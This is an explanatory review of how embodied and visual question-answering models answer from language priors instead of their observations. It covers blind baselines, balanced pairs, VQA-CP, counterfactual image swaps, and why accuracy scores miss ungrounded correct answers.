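# Language-prior shortcuts in embodied question answering: answers that ignore what the agent observed, and why success metrics miss them

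## The task, and how an answer can be right without being observed

In embodied question answering (EQA), a research task in artificial intelligence, an agent answers a question about a place after observing it from its own viewpoint. The agent may be a physical robot or a program that moves a camera through a simulated house. For example, an agent asked which room the kettle is in might start somewhere in the house without a map, go from room to room, find the kettle on a desk in the study, and answer "the study".

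An agent that never leaves the hallway can also answer a question about where the kettle is. Kettles are usually in kitchens, so it answers "the kitchen" and is right in most houses. It gets that answer from the wording of the question, without using anything it observed in the house. Someone who sees only the answer can't tell this agent from one that walked into the kitchen and looked.

### The task as researchers set it in 2018

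*Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task under that name. Its episodes take place in House3D, a simulator that turns designed 3D models of homes into spaces an agent can move through. The agent starts each episode at a random spot, with a question and the colour picture from a single camera at its own height. It has no floor plan, coordinates or object labels. It can step forward by up to 25 centimetres, turn nine degrees left or right, or stop. Once it stops or has used 100 actions, an answering module picks one answer from a fixed list of 172 colours, rooms and objects.

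The questions in EQA v1, the first release, come from four templates: what room an object is in, what colour it is, what colour the object in a named room is, and what is on, above, below or next to an object. Each template has a small program that runs on the simulator's own records. For "What room is the kettle located in?", the program lists the objects in the house, keeps those that occur only once (two kettles would make the question ambiguous) and looks up the room. EQA v1 has about 5,300 questions over 767 houses, and no house appears in both the training and the test set. Newer models are hard to run on it because its houses come from SUNCG, a collection that is unavailable, as *Grounded, or a Good Guesser?* (Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues, 2025) points out.

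Das and colleagues knew about the kettle problem and illustrated it with refrigerators, which an agent can memorise are almost always in kitchens. So they ran each question on every house it applied to and discarded it if the normalised entropy of the answers was below 0.5. Normalised entropy is 0 when the answer is the same in every house and 1 when all the answers are equally common. This filter is fairly loose. On the usual normalisation, a question with two possible answers still passes when one of them is correct in 88 houses out of 100.

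### Two settings, and the difference from questions about a picture

In the 2018 task, the agent chooses its own movements before it answers. *OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues) calls this the active setting and gives the example of a household robot that goes to check whether there are canned tomatoes at home. The paper also describes an episodic-memory setting, in which the agent answers from a recorded tour. Its example is someone wearing smart glasses who has lost her keys. The glasses can't be sent to search the house, but they may have filmed the keys on the kitchen island an hour ago. Formally, an episodic-memory item consists of a question, a history of observations and a reference answer. An active item replaces the history with a simulator in its starting state, and the agent has to create its own history of observations.

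In visual question answering (VQA), an older task related to both, the agent answers a question about a given image and does not move. EQA makes sense only where the agent sees part of the place at a time. Shelton and colleagues observe that if one view showed everything, the agent would not need to act. The episodic-memory setting lies between the two, since the agent deals with a whole place but someone else has already chosen the views.

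For OpenEQA, two further annotators watched each tour and discarded any question they found unanswerable, ambiguous or wrongly answered, so the evidence for each remaining question is somewhere in the recording. In the active setting, the same check shows only that some route through the house would have revealed the answer, not that the agent took such a route.

### Four links from viewpoint to answer

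*Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that passes a kettle on its way to the sink. If someone later asks which room held the kettle, the robot can answer without looking again, provided that it reached a useful viewpoint, its camera recorded the evidence there, the system retained that record, and the answer used it. Each of these steps can fail separately.

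Getting close to the object is not enough to answer well. Das and colleagues gave their answering module the frames from the shortest path to the object, which ends right at the target, and the correct answer's average rank in the module's list was 3.21. One of their agents, navigating on its own from 30 actions away, did better, at 2.99. Their explanation is that the shortest path brings the camera up to the object without necessarily giving the best vantage or context. For example, a close-up of a kettle shows little of the room around it.

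The kettle can be in front of the camera and the image can still record too little of it to answer the question. In the simulated houses that Garg and colleagues use, an object counts as visible once it covers 0.05% of a 256 × 256 pixel image, which is about 33 pixels, or a square just under six pixels on a side.

An agent may see an object but not retain it long enough to answer. The 2018 answering module reads only the last five frames before the agent stops, so it can't use a view of a kettle from twenty steps earlier. Later systems keep more frames, but not all of them. The caption-based agents built by Majumdar and colleagues use 50 evenly spaced frames from a recorded tour, or 75 from the agent's own exploration, and miss anything that appears only between sampled frames.

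Even when a model is given the right frame, it can answer without using it. This failure is the hardest to detect, because a response given with the image doesn't show by itself whether the image affected it. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of vision-language models (VLMs, which take images and text and produce text), therefore tests each question with and without its image and compares the two responses.

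A correct answer doesn't prove that any of the four links held. If one breaks, the agent can still give the usual answer, which is often true. Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019), in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*, show this happening in EQA v1. They plot the 2018 agent's route on a floor plan next to its answer, and in one episode the answer is correct although the agent is far from the object in question. They call the prediction "right but not for the right reason". Wrong answers are not much more informative about the links, since an agent that never saw the kettle and one that saw it but lost the frame may make the same mistake.

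### Priors, shortcuts and grounded answers

The fallback is the *language prior*, the probability of each answer given only the question's text and any answer options. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) write it as p(a | q) for answer a and question q, and write the probability given an image v as well as p(a | q, v). A prior can help an agent decide where to look, which is why Das and colleagues want theirs to reason that a car is probably in the garage. It becomes a problem when the agent answers from the prior instead of from what it observes.

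A *shortcut* is any cue that yields correct answers on a benchmark without the ability the benchmark is meant to test. The language prior is the best-studied shortcut in EQA, but there are others. For example, Garg and colleagues generated some questions about how many rooms the robot entered. In certain test conditions, the model received a few frames picked for the question, and the number of frames often equalled the number of rooms. A model could therefore do well on these questions by counting the frames without using their contents.

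To find out how well a model can answer using the prior alone, researchers test a *blind model*, which gets the question but no observations. A *sighted model* gets both. Blind models have done well enough on EQA benchmarks to cause concern. But testing them would not reveal the frame-counting shortcut, because they receive no frames to count.

A *grounded answer* is one that the agent's own observations support and that would have changed had they shown otherwise. Both halves of this definition are needed. Ahmed and colleagues formalise something close to the second half, as a property of a model:

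G = E[ KL( p(· | q, v) ‖ p(· | q, v′) ) ]

Here v′ is another image that could have come with the same question, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. G is the average shift in the model's answers when one image replaces the other, and it is zero exactly when the answers never depend on the image.

However, a model can also get a positive G by reacting to something irrelevant, for example by answering "the study" because of the wallpaper when no kettle is in view. In *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) therefore test what the model reacts to. They run each question with all the objects in the image, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. An answer counts as well grounded if it stays the same when the model gets only the relevant objects and changes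 when it gets only the irrelevant ones.

This test takes no account of whether the answer is correct. Correctness and grounding can thus come apart in both directions, which gives four cases. For the kettle they look like this:

| | Grounded | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The kettle is in the study. The agent films it on the desk there and answers "the study". | The kettle is in the kitchen. The agent never leaves the hallway and answers "the kitchen", where kettles usually are. |
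| **Wrong** | The kettle stands in an open-plan space that the reference answer calls the kitchen. The agent's frames show it beside a dining table, and it answers "the dining room". | The kettle is in the study. The agent never leaves the hallway and answers "the kitchen". |

The agent does the same thing in both ungrounded cases, and only the house differs. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) tests this situation with text tables in place of houses. Each table had a missing entry that a single tool call would have filled in. In one set of 64 cases, the language model gave 21 definite answers without making the call. Eleven were right by accident and ten were wrong. Bronder could identify all 21 as unsupported without consulting the hidden entry, by trying each value it might have had and checking whether the correct answer changed. The hidden entry affects whether an answer is correct,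 but whether the answer is supported depends on what the model had seen.

Correct but ungrounded answers are common, at least for still images. Reich and colleagues tested ten model configurations on GQA, a set of image questions annotated with the relevant objects. In every configuration, correct answers with bad grounding outnumbered those with good grounding. For UpDn, a widely used model, correct answers with bad grounding made up 42% of all questions, and those with good grounding made up 16%. Some of that gap may come from the annotations. If a question about a football shirt is annotated with only one player, and the teammates wear the same shirt, the answer is still visible after that player is removed. But *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) reports a similar result using a different measure. Even after training meant to direct two models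 to the relevant image regions, 70% and 80% of their correct answers were what the study calls "Correctly Predicted but Improperly Grounded".

These models are now old. *Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen recent models on scenes split into layers, with one object per layer, and asked them to name the layers that supported their answers. As questions required more layers, the models' ability to name the right ones fell much faster than their answer accuracy. This evidence is weaker, because a model may use the right layer but name the wrong one.

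### Why nobody notices

Usage varies on whether all this counts as hallucination, the usual word for a model's inventions. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the word for details that a model makes up inside an otherwise valid situation, such as an invented citation in an essay or an extra object in a real photograph. It uses "mirage" for cases where a model describes an image nobody gave it. For EQA, it is more useful to distinguish faults by how people discover them. People normally notice a hallucination because it is wrong, as when someone goes to the kitchen and finds no kettle. They can't detect an ungrounded correct answer this way, and it also passes under the usual metrics, which compare answers with a reference. Ahmed and colleagues add that people who check a model's output often haven't seen its input, so they don't notice a missing observation unless the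 output indicates it.

A correct answer may be enough for kettles, even if the agent ignored what it observed. Shelton and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the operator of a search-and-rescue robot wants to know what is behind a concrete slab. Telling the operator what is often behind concrete slabs doesn't help. The operator is asking because this slab may be an exception, and the prior is wrong about exceptions.

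Their benchmark, built in the video game Minecraft, includes a milder example of this. One question asks whether there are cobwebs on the houses to the southwest. In one world, the player turns and sees cobwebs on a sandstone house, so the answer is yes. In another, the player has to walk into the house to look and finds none, so the answer is no. The question is worded identically in both worlds, so general knowledge about cobwebs does not help determine which answer is right.

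## What an accuracy score can show about the use of observations

The cobweb question is asked in two Minecraft worlds and has a different correct answer in each, so a blind model, which gets only the text, cannot be right about both. The same reasoning gives the exact maximum score that a blind model can reach on any benchmark.

### The best score without looking

A blind model receives the same input every time a question comes up, whichever house the question is about. Suppose it gives answer a to question q. It is right in the share of houses where a is correct, which is p(a | q). Its best choice is therefore the most common correct answer. Switching at random between answers does not help, because that only averages their shares, and an average can't exceed the largest of them. Averaging over all the questions, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the best accuracy open to a blind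 model:

B = Σ_q p(q) · max_a p(a | q)

Here is an invented benchmark with four questions, each asked in ten houses:

| Question | Correct answers in the ten houses | Best blind accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| What room is the fridge in? | kitchen 9, garage 1 | 0.9 |
| What room is the kettle in? | kitchen 8, study 2 | 0.8 |
| Is there a rug in the bedroom? | yes 5, no 5 | 0.5 |
| What colour is the sofa? | grey 4, brown 3, blue 3 | 0.4 |

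B is the average of the last column, 0.65. A model that always answers "kitchen" is right 17 times out of 40, or 42.5%. Someone who checked the benchmark only against its most common answer would underestimate the best blind model's accuracy by 22.5 percentage points.

Benchmark builders often try to prevent guessing by balancing the answers across the whole dataset, for example with equal numbers of "yes" and "no", but Shelton and colleagues show why this isn't enough. In their example, the environments always contain dogs and never contain cats. Half the questions ask whether there are dogs and half ask whether there are cats, so the answers are balanced and a model that always says "yes" gets 50%. But p(yes | dogs) and p(no | cats) are both 1, so B is also 1, and a blind model can answer every question correctly.

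Balanced pairs remove this problem. If every question comes with two environments that have different correct answers, each answer has probability one half given the question, and B is 0.5. This holds even if the model has memorised the entire benchmark, provided that the text, including any answer options, is identical for both environments. A blind model that always gives the same answer to the same text is right in at most one environment of each pair. A blind model that samples its answers can score slightly above or below 0.5 by chance, as a blind GPT-4o did with 50.7% on the pairs that Shelton and colleagues built.

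### One total, many explanations

B limits blind models only. A sighted model's score is harder to interpret, because a sighted model can guess too. Suppose it answers a share u of the questions from what it observed and guesses the rest. If its accuracy is s on the first group and b on the second, then

accuracy = u·s + (1 − u)·b

An evaluation normally reports only the total. A total of 60% fits every row of this table:

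| Share answered from observation (u) | Accuracy on those (s) | Accuracy of guesses (b) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 60% | 60% |
| 25% | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 80% | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| 100% | 60% | – | 60% |

The agent in the first row never used its camera, and the one in the last row always used it but often misread what it saw. They need quite different fixes, and a developer can't tell from the total which fix an agent needs.

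Balanced pairs narrow the range by holding b at 50%. Since s can't exceed 100%, a total of 60% then requires u to be at least (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 20%, though it could still be as high as 100%. The lower limit assumes that the model is equally likely to guess in either environment of a pair. That assumption fails for a model that says "yes" when it sees cobwebs and otherwise defaults to "no". Such a model guesses mostly in environments without cobwebs, where "no" is correct, so its guesses are right more than half the time.

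### Why subtracting the blind score doesn't work

Subtracting a blind model's accuracy from the sighted model's accuracy on the same questions does not generally give u, the share of questions the sighted model answers from observation. Suppose, in the method's favor, that the blind model and the sighted model when it guesses both have accuracy b on any group of questions. If the sighted model has accuracy s when it answers from observation, the difference between the total scores is u·(s − b). This equals u only if answers from observation are always right and guesses are always wrong.

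The difference is usually smaller than u, because the evidence and the prior often agree. Suppose a blind model scores 80% on a benchmark, and an agent always looks and never makes a mistake. The agent beats the blind model by only 20 points, although all of its answers are grounded. On the other 80% of questions, the agent uses what it saw but gives the same answer that the blind model guesses.

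Observations can also make a model miss questions that it would have guessed correctly, for example if a blurred frame leads it to mistake the kettle for a vase. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, write the accuracy gap between a full model and a restricted one as gains (the share of items that only the full model gets right) minus losses (the share that only the restricted model gets right). Their example comes from a benchmark outside EQA, where the task is to find the turn at which an AI agent's run went wrong. GPT-4.1 read each run up to the current turn, while a simple word-based classifier saw one turn at a time. Each was right on 82 of 163 failures, so the gap was zero. But both were right on only 36 of the same failures, and each was right on 46 that the other missed. Similarly, Garg and colleagues found that an exploring agent in EQA did better than its blind counterpart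 on some types of question and worse on others, so their totals were nearly identical.

A high blind score doesn't prove that the sighted model is guessing, because the blind model is often a separate model trained without the observations. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. On SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, a model given only the hypothesis reached 70% accuracy, and one given both sentences reached 91%.

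Srikanth and Rudinger then picked examples from SNLI and a related dataset that looked solvable by shortcut. They rewrote only the context, by hand, so that the correct label changed. The full models were right on 75% to 90% of the rewritten examples for seven of the eight kinds of label change, and on 42% for the eighth. So the shortcut was available, but the models mostly didn't follow it. The paper calls such baselines "agnostic warning signs".

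### What a low blind score leaves open

A benchmark may not require vision even if a blind model scores near chance on it, because B describes the best possible blind model and the one tested may have missed a pattern. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They gave a language model, Qwen2-7B, only the text of several visual benchmarks. They scored it once without further training, and once after training it on four-fifths of a benchmark's questions and testing it on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had tested it on every question.

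Before training, two of the benchmarks looked about equally hard to guess. The model scored 24.2 on MMStar, which was curated to require vision, and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, which has questions about space in videos. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. VSI-Bench questions are generated from templates, which leaves patterns that models can learn without seeing the test set. For example, the answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made with the same templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with vision and by 18.8 points without.

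A blind model, however good, can't expose a shortcut that uses the observation itself, such as counting frames. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme case. They copied every SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced each premise with the name of its label. A model that sees only the hypothesis can't score above one third, by the same argument that gives one half for balanced pairs. A model that sees both sentences can read the label in the premise and answer every example correctly without doing any inference. A test with only the premise would expose this shortcut, so they also made a version in which the label depends on two code words, one in each sentence, and can't be worked out from either sentence alone.

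These datasets are artificial, but Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised a hypothesis-only model's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples it had previously failed. Given the word "camera", for instance, it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. In the closest training examples, children were smiling at cameras.

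Balanced pairs have the same weakness. If every "yes" world in a Minecraft benchmark happened to be a desert, a blind model would still score 50%, but a model that can see the world could answer from the colour of the sand.

### Changing what the model observes

A sounder test is to keep the model and the question the same, change the observation so that a different answer is correct, and check whether the model's answer changes too. The agent in the hallway fails this test because it answers "the kitchen" wherever the experimenter puts the kettle.

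Changing the observation is a better test than deleting it. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out that a model's behaviour is hard to interpret when part of its input is missing, because it was not trained on such inputs. They therefore replace the image with one from another example and count how many answers change. On VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs, this changed 65.1% of the answers from one model, BLIP, and 63.6% from another, ViLT. Inattention does not explain all of the unchanged answers, because the old answer was sometimes still correct for the new image. This was true of 8% of the swapped pairs in a sample they checked by hand, mostly because the answer to a yes/no question was "no" for both images.

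Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, turn the swap into a measure of how much a model relies on one of its inputs. For images, it is

P = (accuracy with the right image − accuracy with an image from a random other example) / Z

Z, which makes scores comparable, is either the model's own accuracy or the room for improvement over always giving the most common answer. On VQA v2, the accuracy of the model LXMERT fell from 69.0% to 36.5% after the swap, a drop of 32.5 points, or about 47% of its original accuracy. CSS was the most accurate of three models that Gat and colleagues compared on a related benchmark. Its accuracy on yes/no questions fell only from 83.1% to 82.5%, so it barely depended on which picture CSS received.

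The perceptual score is a difference between two accuracies, so gains and losses can cancel in it as well, and it can be negative. It also depends on the benchmark. Suppose a model always reads the colour of a fridge correctly, 90% of fridges are white and the rest are black, and each picture is swapped for one of another fridge. The two fridges have the same colour 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so the model's answer is still correct that often after the swap, and this perfectly grounded model scores just 0.18. Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, criticise the score on related grounds. They compute it separately for swaps between examples with the same answer and swaps between examples with different answers, because the two push the score in opposite directions.

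More recent tests make the change deliberately. *VisualFLIP* (2026) uses a language model to plan the smallest image edit that changes the correct answer, with a list of everything that must stay unchanged. *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?* (2026) makes such edits to rooms, such as removing the keyboards or moving a lamp below the table. *CARE-3D* (2026) also edits irrelevant evidence, as a control, and checks that the answer stays the same.

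Such edits can reveal failures that a blind test misses. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked models yes/no questions about whether an object was in a picture. Without the picture, the models' accuracy fell to near chance, so they depended on it. But when Lan and colleagues replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models still said the original was there in 27% to 63% of cases, apparently relying on the rest of the scene instead of the part the question was about.

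Counting changed answers can also understate how much an observation affected a model. Lan and colleagues measured how strongly the models preferred "yes" to "no" and found that removing or replacing the object weakened this preference even when the answer remained "yes".

### When the prior gives the right answer

All of this might seem to assume that an agent should ignore its prior, and that would be bad advice. Suppose that 90% of fridges are white and the rest are black. An agent's sensor reports the right colour 80% of the time, and it reports black. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the fridge is white is

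P(white | reports black) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

White is still more than twice as likely as black, so the agent should answer "white" despite the sensor's report. Over many houses, it will be right 90% of the time if it always answers "white" and 80% of the time if it always repeats the sensor's report. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to correct models without retraining them, makes a similar point about ambiguous images, where suppressing a language prior "can also remove a useful inference".

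This case is a problem for the tests above. If the sensor had reported white, the probability of white would have been 0.97. The agent answers "white" either way, so a test that counts changed answers can't distinguish it from an agent with no sensor. The observation does change the agent's confidence, which falls from 0.97 to 0.69. A measure that compares whole probability distributions, like the G of Ahmed and colleagues, would detect this change if the model's probabilities were available.

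This agent also scores poorly on balanced pairs. If every white fridge in the benchmark has a black counterpart, the agent scores 50% because it answers "white" every time, while an agent that just repeats its sensor reading scores 80%. In ordinary kitchens, the first agent is more accurate. Accuracy on balanced pairs is therefore much better evidence of whether a model uses its observations than of how often it would be right in someone's home.

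So it isn't a fault to give the likelier answer when the evidence is weak. It is a fault to present that answer as something the agent saw. If the agent says "the fridge is white", its listener will assume that it looked and saw a white fridge, when in fact its only reading was black. "Probably white, but my sensor reported black" is just as accurate and lets the listener decide whether to check. In the active setting, the agent can also check for itself. A second, independent report of black would bring the probability of black to 0.64 and change the answer. (Two frames from the same spot in the same bad light would not be independent.)

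Failing to update on clear evidence is also a fault. In this example, black becomes the better answer once the sensor is right more than 90% of the time. If the sensor is right 99% of the time and reports black, the probability of black is 0.92, so answering "white" is a mistake under the same rule that justified it when the sensor was less reliable. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tests for this with pairs of original and altered images, where the altered image contradicts what is usually true. A model that follows its prior gives the usual answer to both. Weak evidence can't excuse the second answer, because the contradiction is plainly visible.

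## Still-image question answering: balanced pairs and shifted answer frequencies

Researchers met this problem in questions about photographs before the embodied task had a name. Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015), in *Ask Your Neurons*, trained a neural network on DAQUAR, a set of 12,468 question-answer pairs that people wrote about photographs of indoor scenes. They also trained a version that ignored the photograph. The best sighted version was right on 19.43% of the test questions and the best blind version on 17.15%. People who saw the photographs gave the reference answer 50.20% of the time. People who guessed without them managed only 7.34%, according to the paper's table of results. (Its text gives 7.86%, which in the table is an older system's score.)

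The blind network had an advantage over the people because it had seen thousands of other DAQUAR questions with their answers. Asked how many burner knobs there were, it answered "6", the only answer to that question in the training set, but the new photograph showed four. Asked what was on the stove, it correctly answered "tea kettle". Malinowski and colleagues regard such guesses as a form of common sense. I agree about the kettle, which would be a reasonable guess in many kitchens, but the knob answer reflects only what happened to be in the dataset.

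Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, tried to prevent guessing when they collected 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. They asked crowd workers to stump a "smart robot" with questions that any human could answer while looking at the scene, and told them that the questions had to require the image. Models could still guess many of the answers:

| Questions | Model, question only | Model with image | People, question only | People with image |
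|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.39% | 57.75% | 40.81% | 83.30% |
| Yes/no | 78.41% | 80.50% | 67.60% | 95.77% |
| Number | 34.68% | 36.77% | 25.77% | 83.39% |
| Other | 30.03% | 43.08% | 21.22% | 72.67% |

The image was worth 13 points to the model on "other" questions, but only about two on yes/no and number questions.

Many questions can be answered correctly without the image, partly because the workers were looking at the photograph when they wrote them, and people rarely ask about a clock tower when the picture doesn't show one. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a" gives 87% accuracy. "Tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that start with "What sport is".

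Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, tested three sighted models on this dataset. Given only the first half of each question, the models gave the same answer as for the whole question in 40% to 49% of cases. The researchers also checked how often each model repeated its answer across images, using the 263 questions that occur with at least 25 images each. The simplest model gave the same answer for at least half of the images on 56% of these questions. The other two, which can give more weight to particular regions of the image, did so on 42% and 40%.

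Repeating an answer across different images can be correct. People asked "What covers the ground?" only when the ground was covered in snow, so a perfect model would also say "snow" every time. When a model gave the same answer for just over half of a question's images, its accuracy was higher than its average over the whole dataset. Agrawal and colleagues therefore call this behaviour "in some sense 'correct'" given the training data. The models had learned the dataset's statistics, as their training objective required.

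### Balanced pairs in VQA v2

Goyal and colleagues changed the dataset instead of the models. They tried to find a second image for every question, similar to the first but with a different correct answer. For each image, they found its 24 nearest neighbours using features from an image-recognition network. A crowd worker saw these 24 images with the question and the original answer, and picked one for which the question made sense but the answer was different. For example, "What is the woman doing?" needed another picture of a woman. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image, and their most common answer became the correct one.

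This did not always produce a pair. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable image among the 24, sometimes because the object was so small that the neighbours didn't contain it, and sometimes because other answers were rare, as with bananas that aren't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the ten new workers settled on the original answer.

The 50% limit for blind models on balanced pairs therefore applies only loosely to the finished dataset, VQA v2. A question-only model scored 67.01% on its yes/no questions. The missing pairs and the scoring rule probably both explain some of the excess over 50%. The rule gives an answer full marks even if only a few of the ten people gave it, so when people split evenly between "yes" and "no", both answers count as correct.

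Balancing did lower the scores of existing models. The table shows a question-only model and MCB, the winner of a 2016 competition on the original dataset:

| Model | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Trained and tested on balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.21% | 41.40% | 43.01% |
| MCB | 60.36% | 54.22% | 59.14% |

The new images resemble the old ones, which makes them harder to tell apart and might explain some of MCB's fall, but it can't explain why the question-only model fell by slightly more. MCB recovers most of its loss in the last column, partly because the balanced training set is about twice as large as the original. When Goyal and colleagues trained MCB on a balanced set of the original size, it reached 56.08%, so balance recovered about two points and the extra data another three.

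The pairs also allow a stricter score that counts a question only if the model is right about both images. Goyal and colleagues calculated it for HieCoAtt, another attention model. Trained on the original data, HieCoAtt scored 50.31% on individual balanced questions but got both images right in only 13.5% of pairs. It gave the same answer for both images in 59.9% of pairs. Training on balanced data raised the share of fully correct pairs to 17.7% and lowered the share of repeated answers to 49.4%.

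### Shifted answer frequencies in VQA-CP

The remaining imbalance in VQA v2 is the same in training and test, so a model still gains by learning it. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed this advantage by making the answer frequencies differ between the two, and called the new version VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

They pooled the training and validation questions and grouped them by their opening words and correct answer. For instance, all the "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" formed one group, and those with the answer "black" formed another. They then assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set. For questions that start this way, a model might see many white objects in training but only black or red ones in the test. They also tried to ensure that the words in the test questions and answers occurred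 somewhere in training, so that the model had a chance to learn what "black" means.

On the version made from VQA v2, a question-only model's accuracy fell from 43.01% to 15.95%. Accuracy also fell sharply for models that use the image, from 59.71% to 36.33% for MCB and from 52.02% to 24.96% for SAN, a widely used model. On yes/no questions, MCB's accuracy dropped from 77.91% to 41.01%. A model that simply failed to interpret the image would get about half of these questions right. To score lower, it has to lean systematically towards answers that were common in training and are now usually wrong.

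Even so, these models did use the image, since MCB scored 20 points higher than the question-only model. A model that weighs evidence well could also lose accuracy here, because the best policy when the evidence is unclear is to give the usual answer, as with the unreliable fridge sensor. This policy fails if the test set reverses which answers are usual. VQA-CP shows how strongly a model's answers depend on the training frequencies, but not how much dependence is too much.

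### Training with a question-only branch

Many researchers then tried to raise accuracy on VQA-CP. One family of methods adds a question-only branch, a small model that receives no image and trains alongside the main one. In *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018), the branch learns to answer from the main model's internal encoding of the question. Training adjusts this encoding to make the branch less accurate while keeping the main model's answers accurate.

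*RUBi* (2019) uses the question-only branch to change how much the main model learns from each example. During training, it multiplies the main model's score for each answer by a number between 0 and 1 from the branch. Suppose the question is what colour the bananas are, and the branch favours "yellow". If the bananas are yellow, the multiplied scores produce a small error and the main model changes little. If they are green, the branch pushes the scores towards the wrong answer, so the error is larger and the main model changes more. After training, *RUBi* discards the branch.

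Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, object that discarding the branch also loses useful information, for instance that the answer to "what color" must be a colour. They keep it and subtract its effect. Their model gives each possible answer three scores: z_q from the question, z_v from the image and z_k from the two together. One of their two ways of combining the scores is

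h(z_q, z_v, z_k) = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. At test time, the method calculates h a second time with a constant c in place of z_v and z_k. The constant is the same for every answer and represents having no image. The method then chooses the answer with the largest difference:

TIE = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) − h(z_q, c, c)

TIE stands for "total indirect effect", a term from causal inference. Here it is the effect of the question and image minus the direct effect of the question.

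Here is how this works with invented scores for two photographs of bananas, taking c as 0:

| Photograph | Answer | z_q | z_v + z_k | h with image | h without image | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly green | yellow | 3 | 0 | −0.049 | −0.049 | 0.000 |
| Clearly green | green | 0 | 2 | −0.127 | −0.693 | 0.566 |
| Probably yellow | yellow | 3 | 0.5 | −0.030 | −0.049 | 0.019 |
| Probably yellow | green | 0 | 0.1 | −0.644 | −0.693 | 0.049 |

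For the clearly green bananas, the ordinary score h is highest for "yellow", and the subtraction corrects the answer to "green". But the subtraction also gives "green" for the other photograph, where the question and the image both point to "yellow". "Yellow" already had a high score without the image, so the image could add little to it. The results depend heavily on the constant c, and with c = 1 the method would get both photographs right. Niu and colleagues set c during training so that the distribution of answers without the image is about as sharp as the one with it.

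On VQA-CP, this version of the method raised the accuracy of its base model, UpDn, from 39.74% to 53.55%. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.27% to 91.15%. Accuracy on "other" questions fell slightly, from 46.05% to 44.97%. When Niu and colleagues trained and tested the same method on the ordinary VQA v2, it scored 82.51% on yes/no questions. The VQA-CP yes/no result is suspicious because it is nearly nine points higher, even though VQA-CP was meant to be the harder test.

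### Gains that did not come from the image

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, explain how scores like this can arise. The way Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP makes the answer frequencies in the test set roughly the reverse of those in training. If "yes" is the usual answer to a type of question in training, "no" is the usual answer in the test. A method can therefore score higher by avoiding answers that were common in training, without getting any better at using the image.

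To demonstrate this, Teney and colleagues wrote a program that does not use the image. It counts how often each answer follows each type of question in training, then picks an answer at random with those odds inverted, so that rare answers become likely. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, more than any published method in their comparison, but 0.02% on "other" questions. They also blocked an ordinary trained model from outputting its top-ranked answer, which raised its yes/no accuracy on the VQA-CP test from 42.98% to 82.44%.

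Two common practices hid this. VQA-CP has no validation set, so many researchers tuned their methods on the test set, which favours any setting that inverts the frequencies. They also usually retrained a method on VQA v2 to check that it hadn't damaged ordinary performance, but "yes" and "no" are about equally common in that dataset, so there is little to invert. Teney and colleagues instead held out 8,000 of the VQA-CP training questions and tested the same trained model on them. On the yes/no questions in this held-out set, the model that couldn't give its first choice fell from 79.45% to 44.12%. They recommend this check and reporting results on "other" questions, where inverted guessing doesn't help.

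Niu and colleagues did run such a check, with mixed results. The version of their method that scored highest on the shifted test, at 55.05%, scored lowest on held-out questions, at 57.86%. But a second version scored 49.74% on the shifted test and 65.47% on held-out questions. UpDn alone scored 64.73% in the similar check by Teney and colleagues, so the second version seems to have gained about ten points on the shifted test without losing ordinary accuracy. Its gain also came from yes/no questions, however, so it isn't clear evidence of better use of the image.

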